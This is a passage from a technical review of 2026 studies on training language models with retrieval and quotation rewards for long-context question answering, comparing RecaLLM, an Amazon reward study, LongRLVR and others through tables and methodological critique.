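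| Added stage (Qwen2.5 7B) | Four ordinary sets | CofCA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.45 | +0.83 |
| RL without retrieval reward | +7.51 | −1.95 |
| Retrieval reward | +1.48 | +3.34 |
| Move to MS MARCO | +1.66 | +3.96 |

RL without the retrieval reward produced most of the improvement on ordinary documents and none on counterfactual ones, as expected from a reward that is the same for remembered and retrieved answers. The retrieval reward added more than twice as much on CofCA, the counterfactual set, as on the ordinary sets. This is the best evidence in the study that rewarding genuine quotations makes a model use its documents more.

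The evidence is still thin. If Wang and colleagues used all 900 counterfactual questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could produce the drop of 1.95 points and, less easily, the rise of 3.34. The largest change, 3.96 points, came with the move to MS MARCO. Every version that made this move also had the retrieval reward, so the change may have nothing to do with quoting. Wang and colleagues say on their project page that the CofCA results prove CARE can "ground its reasoning firmly in the provided text", but these figures are too weak to support that claim.

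A higher CofCA score can also mean better reasoning rather than more reliance on the document. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 had an F1 of 82.3 on HotpotQA and 62.8 on CofCA's two-fact questions, and they attributed the gap largely to memory. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, object that the two sets contain different questions, which could explain the whole gap. This objection doesn't affect the comparison between versions of CARE, since they all answered the same questions, but *MemoReason*'s experimental results do complicate that comparison.

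In that experiment, Tighidet and colleagues kept each question's structure but replaced the real names and numbers in both the question and the document with invented ones. All nine models they tested scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on reasoning questions whose answers changed. But only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers repeated the real-world fact. Current models seem to reason less well about unfamiliar material, and rarely fail by repeating memorized facts. CARE's gain on CofCA might therefore come from handling unfamiliar names better, with no change in how often memory overrides the document.

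A model's answer also depends on how the documents are written. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared 31 models and found that every one was more likely to give a false answer when given a fluent false passage of about 120 tokens than when given a bare false statement. The median rise in probability was 0.19. CofCA's rewritten passages are also fluent, so a model may accept them more readily than it would accept a single altered word.

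A harder test would keep questions the model may be able to answer from memory. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) kept the original MuSiQue questions and rewrote the gold passages so that every step led to an invented answer. Qwen2.5 7B, the model from CARE's ablation, fell from an F1 of 47.36 with the true passages to 31.18 with the false ones. With no passages it scored 1.27, so memory barely helped it reach the invented answers. Wang and colleagues' study predates this test and doesn't report how often CARE's wrong answers on CofCA matched real facts.

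A perfect score on such a test would show that CARE's answers depend on the document, but not whether they depend on the quotation.

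## RecaLLM: exact copying enforced between two markers

CARE's reward makes misquoting less likely, but the trained model can still misquote. In RecaLLM, which Whitecross and Rahimi published in April 2026, a program blocks every token that would make a quotation inexact. They built it to address a problem they call "lost in thought", in which a model becomes worse at retrieving information from its own input after even a short stretch of reasoning.

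### Looking something up after reasoning

Whitecross and Rahimi gave five open models a table of at least 200 entries, each pairing a number (the key) with a random ten-character code (the value). In the direct version, the prompt gives the key and the model returns the value. In the reasoning version, the key is the answer to a maths problem that the model has to solve first.

A wrong result in the reasoning version could come from a maths error alone, so they added a third test. For each model and input length, they took 200 problems the model had solved correctly and cut off its output where it first tried to look up the value. They then restated the key and copied the start of its table entry exactly, so the model only had to continue with the value.

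The table shows the percentage of correct values. Short inputs are 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and long ones are 64,000 to 128,000.

| Model | Direct, short | After reasoning, short | Entry begun, short | Direct, long | After reasoning, long | Entry begun, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 27.1 | 40.7 | 25.5 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 61.1 | 32.0 | 32.8 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
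| ProLong 8B | 79.5 | 7.7 | 22.2 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 | 33.0 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off | 82.2 | 47.6 | 53.2 | 43.2 | 8.8 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking on | 72.9 | 53.4 | 52.5 | 37.0 | 14.9 | 17.9 |

Every model did much worse after reasoning, and starting the entry for them recovered only part of the loss. In one case, Qwen3 correctly worked out that the key was 2880, listed more than 250 keys, and gave a wrong code. When the researchers typed "2880," for the model, it gave the same wrong code.

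Whitecross and Rahimi conclude that the models fail at copying rather than at identifying what to look for. This conclusion is slightly too narrow, because a model that has just read "2880," still has to find the right row among hundreds before copying from it.

The comparison between direct lookup and lookup after reasoning also has a flaw. Some prompts put the question before the table, so in the direct version the model already knows which key it needs when it reads the table. In the reasoning version, it can't know the key until it has finished reading, wherever the question appears. Part of the gap may therefore come from learning the key late, and inserting the key afterwards doesn't remove that disadvantage.

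Qwen3 allows a cleaner test because thinking can be turned on or off in the same model. On direct lookup, where the prompt gives the key in both cases, turning thinking on lowered its score from 82.2 to 72.9 on short inputs and from 43.2 to 37.0 on long ones. This supports the claim that reasoning itself hurts performance, but the drops are far smaller than the 53 points Llama lost.

R1-Distill failed in another way. It wrote about 2,000 fewer tokens in the reasoning version than in the direct one on short inputs, yet its score fell by almost half. When it had solved the problem, it tried to look up the value only 41% of the time.

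Li and Wang, in *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, found a similar decline in a different task. After a model wrote at length about one of several related items in its input, its recall of the others fell by 11 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 25 points for the 72B version. Asking the model to list every item by name reversed almost all of the loss, but only if the request came after the long passage. The same request made beforehand recovered half as much in the smaller model and made recall worse in the larger one. After the list, the model paid less attention to the original items than before, so Li and Wang think the list helps by giving the model a more recent copy to use. If so, a retrieval step should work best just before the model needs the evidence, which is where RecaLLM places it.

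It is less clear why reasoning would do this. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, offer a partial explanation. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens it can see. If *m* distractors have scores no more than Δ below that of the right token, the right token's share is at most

1 / (1 + *m* e^(−Δ)).

With Δ = 5, the limit is 43% for 200 such distractors and 7% for 2,000. In their tests, which included finding a bug in a growing body of code, extra thinking helped Qwen3 models on short inputs but hardly at all on long ones.

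This explains why lookup gets harder as inputs grow, but not why a little reasoning should matter so much. In most of the models above, the reasoning added about 100 to 1,300 tokens to an input of many thousands. Those tokens could matter if they closely resembled the target, as they did when Qwen3 wrote out 250 keys.

Reasoning doesn't always hurt retrieval. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) asked models to count up to 20 items scattered through a text, and thinking raised one model's accuracy from 36.7% to 100% on passages of 1,000 tokens. In *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, Yu, Qi and colleagues likewise found that models could do some basic lookups only with enough written steps. In the counting task, the model reasons by fetching the items one by one, while in the key-value test it reasons about something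 else before doing a single lookup.

### The copying rule

The model's own predictions determine when it writes the two tokens that start and end a quotation. Between them, once the model has copied the tokens *r*₁ … *r*ₖ, a program allows the next token *x* only if the whole sequence *r*₁ … *r*ₖ *x* occurs somewhere in the input. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero, except for the one that ends the quotation.

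Take a ten-word text, with each word as one token: "the north gate opens at nine, the south at ten".

| Copied so far | Places that match | What the model can write next |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | any of the eight different words |
| the | 2 | north, south, or end |
| the south | 1 | at, or end |
| the south at | 1 | ten, or end |

The model can't write "the south at nine", although "at nine" occurs elsewhere in the text, because no single place contains the whole sequence. The program only has to keep a list of the places that still match, and in ordinary text that list shrinks quickly. It updates the list on a separate processor while the model computes its next token, so the rule adds almost no time.

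The rule guarantees that a quotation is exact, but not that it is relevant. If asked when the south gate opens, the model could quote "the north gate opens at nine" without breaking the rule. It could also quote the question itself, which is part of the input.

In a table lookup, though, the rule also helps the model find the right value, in addition to preventing typing errors. Suppose the key 2880 occurs only once in the input. Once the model has written "2880," inside a quotation, the only text that can follow is the correct value. The program has in effect searched the input for the key, so the model no longer needs to find the row, which is the step that failed in the experiment above. The rule helps much less with an ordinary question, because the main difficulty is choosing which sentence to quote, and the program plays no part in that choice.

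Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *When Copying Is Hard* that a copying rule is of little use by itself. They asked three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to reproduce random keys and passages from contracts, scientific papers and code. On average, the models copied 51.9% exactly. Typical errors were changing one capital letter in the middle of a long key or continuing past the end of the passage.

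A rule that allowed only continuations found in the source left the average at 51.6%, because it didn't identify where the requested passage began or ended. It scored zero on contracts, where the clause had to go inside a structured data format. A small trained add-on that also controlled when copying started and stopped reached 70.3%. RecaLLM instead trains the model itself to start and stop copying, which it signals with its two tokens.

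However, ordinary fine-tuning helped even more, raising the average to 91.3% without any copying rule. The add-on then raised it to 95.2%, which suggests that a model already trained to copy may not gain much from being forced to copy.

### Training and the graded reward

Whitecross and Rahimi first trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on the reasoning that GPT-5.2 had annotated with quotations. They discarded examples whose quotations they could not match to the source, which left 1,795 examples, 1,600 for training and 195 for validation.

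They then trained the model with GRPO on about 20,000 questions in ten categories, with inputs of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 16 outputs per question. The categories include questions that need one passage or several, lookups with and without reasoning, ranking passages by relevance, and labelling a new example by finding similar ones in the input. Two categories, short maths problems and counting tasks with too many items to copy, teach the model when not to quote.

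The reward combines scores for format, answer and retrieval, each between 0 and 1:

*R* = 0.2 *R*_format + 0.4 × (*R*_answer + *R*_retrieval) / 2 + 0.4 × √(*R*_answer × *R*_retrieval).

The middle term is additive, so a good answer or good retrieval earns credit on its own. The last term is a geometric mean, which is high only when both are good. The scores have a floor of 0.01, which keeps the mean from falling to zero.

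Suppose the model answers "Copenhagen" to the Sydney Opera House question three times, in the right format but with different quotations. The last column shows how strongly GRPO would push the model toward or away from each output if these three formed the whole group.

| Gold passages quoted | Retrieval score | Format | Additive | Geometric | Total | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.44 | −1.31 |
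| One of two | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.78 | +0.18 |
| Both | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | +1.12 |

A reward for the answer alone would be the same for all three outputs. With RecaLLM's reward, training makes the unsupported answer less likely even though it is correct. A quotation about roof tiles, which got full marks under CARE's looser reward, leaves the total at 0.44. But a wrong answer with both gold passages also gets about 0.44, so a well-sourced mistake scores about the same as a correct guess.

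The retrieval score starts from the overlap between each gold passage and the quotation that matches it best, measured in characters:

F1 = 2 × shared characters / (characters in the passage + characters in the quotation).

For questions about documents, an F1 of 0.4 or higher earns full credit, and a lower F1 earns proportional credit. For table lookups, the threshold is 0.9. The score is the average credit over the gold passages.

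With the lower threshold, the model doesn't have to copy whole passages, but the score is also rather coarse. A quotation of 100 characters from a passage of 400 has an F1 of 200/500, or 0.4, so the model can earn full credit for any quarter of the gold passage, even one that doesn't contain the answer. In the Opera House example, it might quote the opening of passage 287 and miss the birthplace. The model can also earn full credit for a quotation that contains the whole passage and is up to four times the passage's length.

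Two penalties multiply this average. One is for quoting too often. Questions that need several passages come with four free quotations, and *d* is the number of further ones per 1,024 tokens of output. The penalty is

(1/2)^(max(0, *d* − 4) / 4).

Eight quotations in 1,024 tokens incur no penalty, while 20 cut the retrieval score to an eighth of its value. Early in training, the models wrote 20 to 40 quotations per answer. That number soon fell to between five and seven, while overlap with the gold passages rose. The other penalty applies to very short quotations and unpaired markers. It halves the score if one of four quotations is under five characters long.

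*LongRLVR* gives a theoretical reason for rewarding each piece of evidence separately. If an answer needs several passages and only the answer is rewarded, finding one passage helps only when the model has found the others too. Suppose a question needs four passages and the model picks each one 30% of the time, independently. It then picks the other three together in only 2.7% of attempts, so rewarding the answer alone provides almost no training signal for picking the fourth.

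*LongRLVR*'s reward also has one term for retrieval alone and another that multiplies the retrieval score by the answer score, although its model cites passage numbers instead of quoting. It gives retrieval that leads to a wrong answer 5% of the maximum reward, compared with about 30% in RecaLLM, excluding the format score. On a set of RULER questions, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with LongRLVR scored 88.9, against 73.2 for answer-only RL. Molfese and colleagues, at Amazon, got the opposite result.

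### Results on RULER and HELMET

The table compares the original models with their RecaLLM versions. The seven rows below the HELMET average are its categories.

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B, original | Qwen2.5 7B, RecaLLM | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Llama 3.1 8B, RecaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RULER average** | 81.8 | 92.8 | 80.9 | 87.7 |
| **HELMET average** | 37.4 | 53.5 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| Finding planted facts | 58.8 | 96.2 | 77.0 | 98.2 |
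| Questions on retrieved passages | 58.6 | 69.4 | 63.0 | 68.1 |
| Labelling from examples | 41.7 | 69.7 | 3.0 | 64.1 |
| Answering with citations | 10.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 24.7 |
| Ranking passages | 17.7 | 46.2 | 21.3 | 53.2 |
| Questions on long documents | 33.2 | 35.5 | 36.3 | 34.8 |
| Summaries | 41.3 | 44.0 | 39.2 | 31.0 |

The average scores rose substantially. For Qwen, the gain on RULER grew with input length, from 6.8 points at 4,000 tokens to 16.1 points at 128,000 tokens, which is more than twelve times the length of the training inputs.

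Most of the HELMET gain is in tasks that resemble lookups. For Qwen, finding planted facts, labelling from examples and ranking passages account for 83% of the gain. The labels in the labelling task are random numbers, so the model has to find a similar example and copy its number exactly. The RL stage included tasks of all three kinds, and some of its labelling questions also used random numbers. Practice at these tasks may explain much of the improvement.

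On long-document questions and summaries, Qwen gained 2 to 3 points, while Llama lost 1.5 points on the questions and 8.2 on the summaries. Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that the difficulty in these tasks is combining evidence rather than finding it. Training helped little with that, because the only long-document questions in the RL stage were multiple-choice, and the model earned the full overlap score on them for quoting anything.

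Both models had to keep using the recall tokens for the method to work at lengths far beyond training. Qwen did so at almost every length tested. Llama quoted less often at 96,000 and 128,000 tokens, and its accuracy on the key-value tasks fell sharply there, most of all on lookup after reasoning. Whitecross and Rahimi attribute the failures to the model drifting away from quoting, but the very long input could have caused both the drop in quoting and the drop in accuracy. Forcing Llama to start a quotation at those lengths would help to distinguish these explanations, but they don't report trying that.

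### What the reward and the copying rule each add

Whitecross and Rahimi trained two more versions of Qwen, one without the retrieval reward and one without the copying rule. The table gives their scores on held-out questions from the ten training categories, averaged over all input lengths.

| Category | Full method | No retrieval reward | No copying rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing one passage | 63.4 | 53.8 | 69.5 |
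| Questions needing several passages | 62.2 | 54.8 | 70.2 |
| Direct lookup | 96.7 | 94.8 | 89.5 |
| Lookup after reasoning | 92.8 | 88.6 | 72.1 |
| Short maths problems | 61.0 | 62.0 | 58.2 |
| Labelling from examples | 77.9 | 75.8 | 78.4 |
| Questions on long documents | 72.2 | 76.0 | 72.2 |
| Counting | 86.5 | 70.1 | 90.6 |
| Ranking passages | 38.8 | 28.0 | 35.3 |
| Listing answers with citations | 61.8 | 51.6 | 58.1 |
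| **Average** | 71.3 | 65.5 | 69.4 |

Removing the retrieval reward lowered scores by 5.8 points on average, and by about 10 on questions that need one passage. Without it, the model largely stopped quoting outside the lookup tasks. On RULER, the original Qwen scored 81.8, the version without the retrieval reward 87.9, and the full method 92.8, so a little under half of the gain depends on this reward.

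The experiment doesn't show which part of the reward matters, because removing the reward also removed the penalties for quoting too often and for malformed quotations. The largest drop, 16.4 points, is on counting questions. These have no gold passages, and the full method gives them full marks for overlap, so the drop must come from the missing penalties or from habits learned in other categories.

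Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the two parts separately in *Copy Less, Ground More* and found that the penalty was essential. They had noticed that reasoning models copy more from the input as it gets longer, and that much of the copied text is irrelevant. On a set of long arithmetic problems, the share of three-token sequences in Qwen-3.5-Plus's reasoning that also occurred in the input rose from 41.5% at 8,000 tokens to 70.8% at 64,000. The share for Claude Opus 4.5, which copied least, rose from 20.0% to 29.7%.

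They trained Qwen3.5 models with RL, giving a reward for the correct answer, a small bonus for wording shared with the gold evidence, and a larger deduction for wording shared with the distractors. With the 9-billion-parameter model and inputs up to 128,000 tokens, rewarding only the answer gave an average score of 70.2 over five benchmarks. Adding the bonus alone lowered the average to 61.9 because the model copied more of everything. Adding the deduction as well raised it to 74.8. RecaLLM's penalty is milder because it counts quotations without checking their relevance, but it probably also keeps the model from earning its reward by copying everything.

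Removing the copying rule lowered the average much less, by 1.9 points, because large gains and losses cancelled out. The score for lookup after reasoning fell by 20.7 points, from 92.8 to 72.1, as one would expect if the program had been doing the search. Scores rose by 6.1 points on questions needing one passage and by 8.0 on those needing several. The nine categories other than lookup after reasoning average 68.9 with the rule and 69.1 without it, so the rule's whole advantage on these tests comes from that one task, which inspired the rule.

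Results on the outside benchmarks were similar. On RULER, the version without the rule scored 92.0, 0.8 points below the full method. Whitecross and Rahimi also tested this version on five of HELMET's seven categories. It scored 8.5 points lower than the full method on finding planted facts, but 8.9 higher on questions about retrieved passages and 7.0 higher on labelling from examples. Its average over the five categories works out at 60.6, compared with 59.0 for the full method.

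Exact copying therefore seems to lower scores on ordinary questions about documents. The model scores higher without the rule on both the held-out questions and HELMET, so the gains are less likely to be due to chance, though each version comes from a single training run. Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that free writing gives the model more flexibility. Under the rule, it can't replace "he" with "Jørn Utzon" or skip a long aside in the middle of a sentence. If it starts copying in the wrong place, such as a sentence about the wrong person, it has to continue with that sentence or end the quotation.

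Even without the rule, training strongly favored exact copying, because one wrong character breaks the match with the gold passage. The study doesn't report how often the version without the rule misquoted. If misquotations were rare, as the results from Zhang, Gao and colleagues suggest they might be for a trained model, a system could let the model write freely and then use string matching to flag inexact quotations. The rule would still be worth enforcing for keys, account numbers or contract clauses, where one wrong character matters.

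### The missing control

Both versions keep the recall tokens, so neither shows what the tokens contribute. The appendices report no control model trained on the same data without them. As with CARE, such a control would be trained on the original reasoning without the quotations, then go through RL on the same 20,000 questions with a reward for the answer and format only. Its results would show how much of the gain comes from practice at similar tasks.

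The closest available comparison is with LoongRL, which was also tested alongside RecaLLM and uses RL on long inputs without recall tokens or a reward for retrieval. On RULER, its 7-billion-parameter version averaged 89.5, compared with 92.8 for RecaLLM and 81.8 for the original Qwen2.5 7B. RecaLLM's lead over LoongRL was larger at 128,000 tokens, where it scored 82.9 and LoongRL scored 76.8. On HELMET's questions about retrieved passages, RecaLLM scored 69.4 and LoongRL 61.6. But LoongRL was trained on different questions and longer inputs, so these differences can't be attributed to the recall tokens.

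The system from Fang and colleagues also has no markers or copying rule, but its reward for evidence still raised scores by 1.5 to 4.6 points over RL that rewarded only the answer, depending on the model and input length. A program can compute the evidence reward by comparing the full reasoning with the gold evidence, so a model can learn to use the right passages without marking where it quotes them.

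## The Amazon experiment in which rewarding only the answer did best

In March 2026, Molfese and colleagues at Amazon published a study that supports the opposite conclusion from RecaLLM's. They trained one model under five rewards, and the version rewarded only for correct answers had the highest average accuracy. This is the strongest evidence so far against requiring a retrieval step.

### Five rewards

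The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a version of Qwen2.5 7B that accepts up to a million tokens. The 28,500 training questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. For each question, a search program found the 500 best-matching Wikipedia passages, and the researchers shuffled these hard distractors together with the gold passages. They kept only inputs of up to 32,000 tokens.

Some of the distractors were actually useful evidence. The researchers looked for passages that resembled the gold ones, had a language model check them, and relabelled as gold those that passed. This raised the average number of gold passages per question from two to about four.

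They then used GRPO with five outputs per question. In the table, 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The last column scores an invented output for the Sydney Opera House question. In it, the model answers "Copenhagen" but uses only passage 287, which gives Utzon's birthplace, and omits passage 112, which names him as the architect. Depending on the version, the model gives passage 287's number, copies the whole passage or quotes a sentence from it.

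| Version | Reward | Score for this output |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | *R*_A = 1[answer is correct] | 1 of 1 |
| Passage numbers | *R*_N = 1[numbers are exactly the gold ones] + *R*_A | 0 + 1 = 1 of 2 |
| Full text | 1[copied text matches the gold passages] + *R*_N | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 of 3 |
| Quotes | 1[all quotes come from gold passages] + *R*_N | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 of 3 |
| Judged reasoning | *J* + *R*_A | depends on the judge |

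In the judged version, the model reasons step by step and cites documents to support each step. Another language model is given the gold passages and the correct answer, and it produces a score, *J*, for both the reasoning and its use of the documents.

The passage-number reward gives no credit for finding one of the two passages, so the output scores the same as one that names two irrelevant passages, or both gold passages and one extra. The full-text reward can score a wrong answer above a correct one. Copying both gold passages and then answering "Aalborg" earns 2 of 3, while the correct answer with one passage missing earns 1.

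### Accuracy on HELMET

Molfese and colleagues tested the models on three HELMET sets of questions about retrieved passages. They prompted each model in the format used in its training, so the models trained to give evidence also gave it here. The first four columns are averages over inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the last two show how HotpotQA scores changed with length.

| Version | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average | HotpotQA, 4K | HotpotQA, 128K |
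|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.0 | 61.1 | 86.6 | 69.6 | 70.3 | 52.3 |
| Original, told which passages are gold | 72.2 | 70.7 | 85.8 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 63.0 |
| Direct-answer SFT | 51.4 | 40.3 | 76.1 | 55.9 | 62.3 | 39.7 |
| RL, answer only | 81.1 | 67.7 | 92.1 | **80.3** | 85.3 | 74.3 |
| RL, passage numbers | 75.2 | 65.5 | 91.0 | 77.2 | 83.7 | 64.0 |
| RL, full text | 67.9 | 56.9 | 85.8 | 70.2 | 86.0 | 56.0 |
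| RL, quotes | 74.1 | 59.1 | 85.5 | 72.9 | 84.7 | 60.0 |
| RL, judged reasoning | 70.6 | 72.8 | 92.3 | 78.6 | 84.3 | 57.0 |

The answer-only version beat the passage-number version on all three sets. Its lead over judged reasoning is less secure, because it comes entirely from HotpotQA, the only one that was also in the training data. On Natural Questions, judged reasoning was 5.1 points better.

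At 4,000 tokens, the five RL versions scored within 2.3 points of each other on HotpotQA, and the full-text version did best. The gaps grew with input length. At 16,000 tokens, well within the training length, the answer-only version scored 85.0 and the full-text version 69.3. Writing out evidence did not reduce accuracy on short inputs, where the passages are easy to find, but the versions that wrote it out lost far more accuracy on long inputs.

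Better retrieval can't explain the whole gain from answer-only training. The original model averaged 76.2 when told which passages were gold, and the answer-only version scored 80.3 without being told. Training must also have taught the model something about using the passages or wording its answers. It may also have made the model more likely to answer from memory. Before training, the model could answer 27.0% of the HotpotQA questions, 32.5% of Natural Questions and 56.2% of TriviaQA with no documents, but the study doesn't report these figures for the trained versions.

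The poor result for SFT is harder to interpret. SFT lowered the HotpotQA score by 8 points even at 4,000 tokens, although the model had just trained on HotpotQA. Direct-answer SFT had clearly improved Mistral-7B in the ICR² experiments, so the cause may be this training run or the use of SFT on a model that was already well tuned. Molfese and colleagues didn't try SFT with a retrieval step, so their result is weak evidence about the comparisons in ALR² and ICR².

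### Tasks unlike the training questions

The researchers also tested the models on whole books, on LongBench v2 and on financial reports from the Loong benchmark. Some inputs were close to a million tokens. The last row shows ordinary RAG, in which the original model read the best-matching chunks, up to 32,000 tokens in total.

| Version | Books, multiple choice | Books, open questions | Books, summaries | LongBench v2 | Financial reports | Average |
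|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.0 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 32.0 | 49.9 | 43.0 |
| Answer only | 70.3 | 38.2 | 31.0 | 31.2 | 55.3 | 45.2 |
| Passage numbers | 71.6 | 34.7 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 51.2 | 43.6 |
| Full text | 70.7 | 31.3 | 30.2 | 31.4 | 47.5 | 42.2 |
| Quotes | 70.7 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 32.0 | 51.5 | 43.1 |
| Judged reasoning | 72.5 | 30.7 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 58.8 | 45.3 |
| RAG | 78.6 | 29.3 | 25.1 | 38.0 | 47.8 | 43.8 |

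Little of the gain on HELMET carried over to other benchmarks. The largest improvement was judged reasoning's 8.9 points on financial reports, where it also beat RAG by 11 points. However, RAG did much better on this task with other amounts of text, scoring 54.9 with 16,000 tokens, which cuts the lead to 3.9 points. RAG beat every trained version on LongBench v2 and on multiple-choice questions about books. Molfese and colleagues suggest that their training suits questions about a few isolated facts and helps less when a model has to combine information from a whole document.

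These tests provide almost no information about the retrieval step itself, because every model received the same prompts, without the evidence formats used in training. The scores show how much each kind of training helped a model that was no longer asked for evidence.

### What training did to attention

If training had improved accuracy by focusing the model on the right passages, the model's attention should have changed. To check, Molfese and colleagues ranked the documents in 32,000-token HELMET inputs by the total attention each received. They compared this ranking with HELMET's order of relevance using NDCG@10, a score that is 100 when the top ten documents are in the ideal order.

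The original model already scored 83.4, and the trained versions scored between 83.6 and 84.1. Across models, the correlation between this score and HELMET accuracy was −0.09. The quotes version had the best ranking but the third-lowest accuracy of the six models. Molfese and colleagues conclude that better ranking doesn't explain the gains, and that the trained models instead became better at using what they attended to and ignoring the rest.

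Training barely changed the ranking, but the correlation between ranking quality and answer quality is nearly meaningless because it rests on only six models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.84 to 0.78. Leaving out the original model changes the correlation to about −0.77, which would suggest that better ranking goes with worse answers.

Total attention may also be the wrong measure. In ICR², a few attention heads picked out gold passages very well, and a change in so few heads could be too small to notice in a sum over all heads.

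A second test gave a similar result. The researchers used a compression method that keeps only the parts of the input that receive the most attention. If training had concentrated attention on the right passages, compression should have hurt the trained models much less than the original. The original model lost 16.1% of its score on average, and the trained models lost only slightly less, 13.9% to 15.2%.

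### Is the format to blame, or the reward?

Molfese and colleagues think that overly strict objectives may make it harder for a model to learn to handle long inputs. A model rewarded only for the answer can use any method that works, while one that must list passages first has to learn that procedure even when another would work better. The results fit this explanation fairly well, since the version that had to copy whole passages did worst of the five. Output length can't fully explain that result, because the judged version also wrote a lot before answering and came second.

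But the versions differ in both format and reward. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to train a model to name its passages before answering but reward it only for the answer. If that model did as well as the answer-only version, the extra reward, rather than the format, would explain the worse results.

There is good reason to suspect that the evidence reward was too strict, since the model earned it only by naming the exact set of gold passages. Suppose a question has four gold passages, and the model names each one half the time, independently, without ever adding a wrong one. It then names the exact set in one output out of 16. In 72% of groups, all five outputs miss it, and the model then learns nothing from the evidence part of the reward. The relabelling made this worse. Many of the added passages probably repeat facts from the original two, so the model could lose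 the point for leaving out a passage it didn't need. The judge was more lenient, since it was meant to accept any useful passage, and judged reasoning did better than the other three versions with an evidence reward.

The study also measures only whether answers are right. It doesn't report retrieval recall or copy accuracy, or test whether the answers depended on the documents. The passage-number version scored an average of 3.1 points lower than the answer-only version, but only the passage-number version gives sources a reader can check. That could make it the better choice for someone reviewing contracts, provided the sources are correct.

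### Why RecaLLM and LongRLVR found the opposite

Removing the retrieval reward lowered RecaLLM's score by 5.8 points. Whitecross and Rahimi gave partial credit for evidence, let the model quote in the middle of its reasoning, taught it the format with SFT before RL, and trained it on ten kinds of task, including lookups that can't be done without the input. The Amazon study did none of these things, so any of them could explain why the results conflict.

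*LongRLVR* helps narrow this down because it used the same Qwen model as the Amazon study. Its model also names passages before answering, and the paper describes no SFT warm-up before RL. Yet adding an evidence reward raised the LongBench v2 score from 32.4 to 38.6 and the average on RULER's question-answering tasks from 66.9 to 78.7. Quoting within the reasoning and an SFT warm-up may help, but an evidence reward can apparently work without either.

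That leaves the shape of the reward and the training questions as the main suspects. If *P* is the share of named passages that are gold and *R* is retrieval recall, LongRLVR scores the evidence as

*F* = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*),

which gives recall more weight than precision. With an answer score *a* between 0 and 1, the total reward is

*a* + 0.1*F* + 0.9*aF*.

The table compares this with the Amazon passage-number reward for a question with two gold passages. Both are percentages of the maximum.

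| Output | Amazon | LongRLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no gold passage | 50% | 50% |
| Right answer, one gold passage | 50% | 78% |
| Right answer, both gold passages and one distractor | 50% | 95% |
| Right answer, exactly the gold passages | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong answer, exactly the gold passages | 50% | 5% |

LongRLVR rewards each step towards the right evidence but gives very little credit for evidence that doesn't lead to a right answer. Both features seem to matter, since results were worse when the evidence reward didn't depend on the answer and also when it depended entirely on the answer. With a reward for evidence alone, the LongBench v2 score rose quickly, then fell.

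The training questions also differed. LongRLVR used 46,000 questions that a large model had written about books, scientific papers and code, and removed the easy ones before training. Its theory about questions that need several passages, described earlier, implies that an evidence reward should matter most on hard ones. When only the answer earns a reward, the signal for choosing a particular passage is at most proportional to

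*p*(1 − *p*)*q*,

where *p* is the chance of choosing that passage and *q* is the chance of having found the others that make it useful. In the earlier example of four passages, each found 30% of the time, this comes to 0.0057. With two passages, each found 80% of the time, it is 0.128, about 23 times larger. The original Qwen model already answered most HotpotQA questions correctly, so rewarding only the answer probably gave it plenty to learn from.

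On LongBench v2, answer-only training lowered the score slightly in both studies, from 32.0 to 31.2 at Amazon and from 33.0 to 32.4 in *LongRLVR*. Their results conflict only on the evidence reward, where the test prompts also differed. The *LongRLVR* model named passages during the test, while Amazon's passage-number model had to answer directly.

### Other comparisons from 2026

Four more studies compare an evidence reward with an answer-only one. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) had the model quote evidence before reasoning, while a second model rated the quotations from 1 to 5. The answer counted twice as much as the evidence in the reward. *LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let the model quote during its reasoning and scored the quotations without gold labels. As a baseline for a more complex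 method, *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) compared the passages a model selected with the gold passages and scored them by F1. *CoEM* (2026) trained a model that reads 800 documents in chunks and keeps notes in a memory.

| Study | Model | Test | Answer only | With evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molfese and colleagues, passage numbers | Qwen2.5 7B | HELMET | 80.3 | 77.2 |
| *LongRLVR* | Qwen2.5 7B | LongBench v2 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
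| Guan and colleagues | Qwen3 14B | Eight tests | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| Guan and colleagues | Qwen3 30B, thinking | Eight tests | 59.2 | 63.1 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | LongBench v2 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
| Gao and Marttinen, baseline | Qwen2.5 14B | LongBench v2 | 38.8 | 40.1 |
| *CoEM* | Qwen3.5 4B | HotpotQA | 81.0 | 85.5 |

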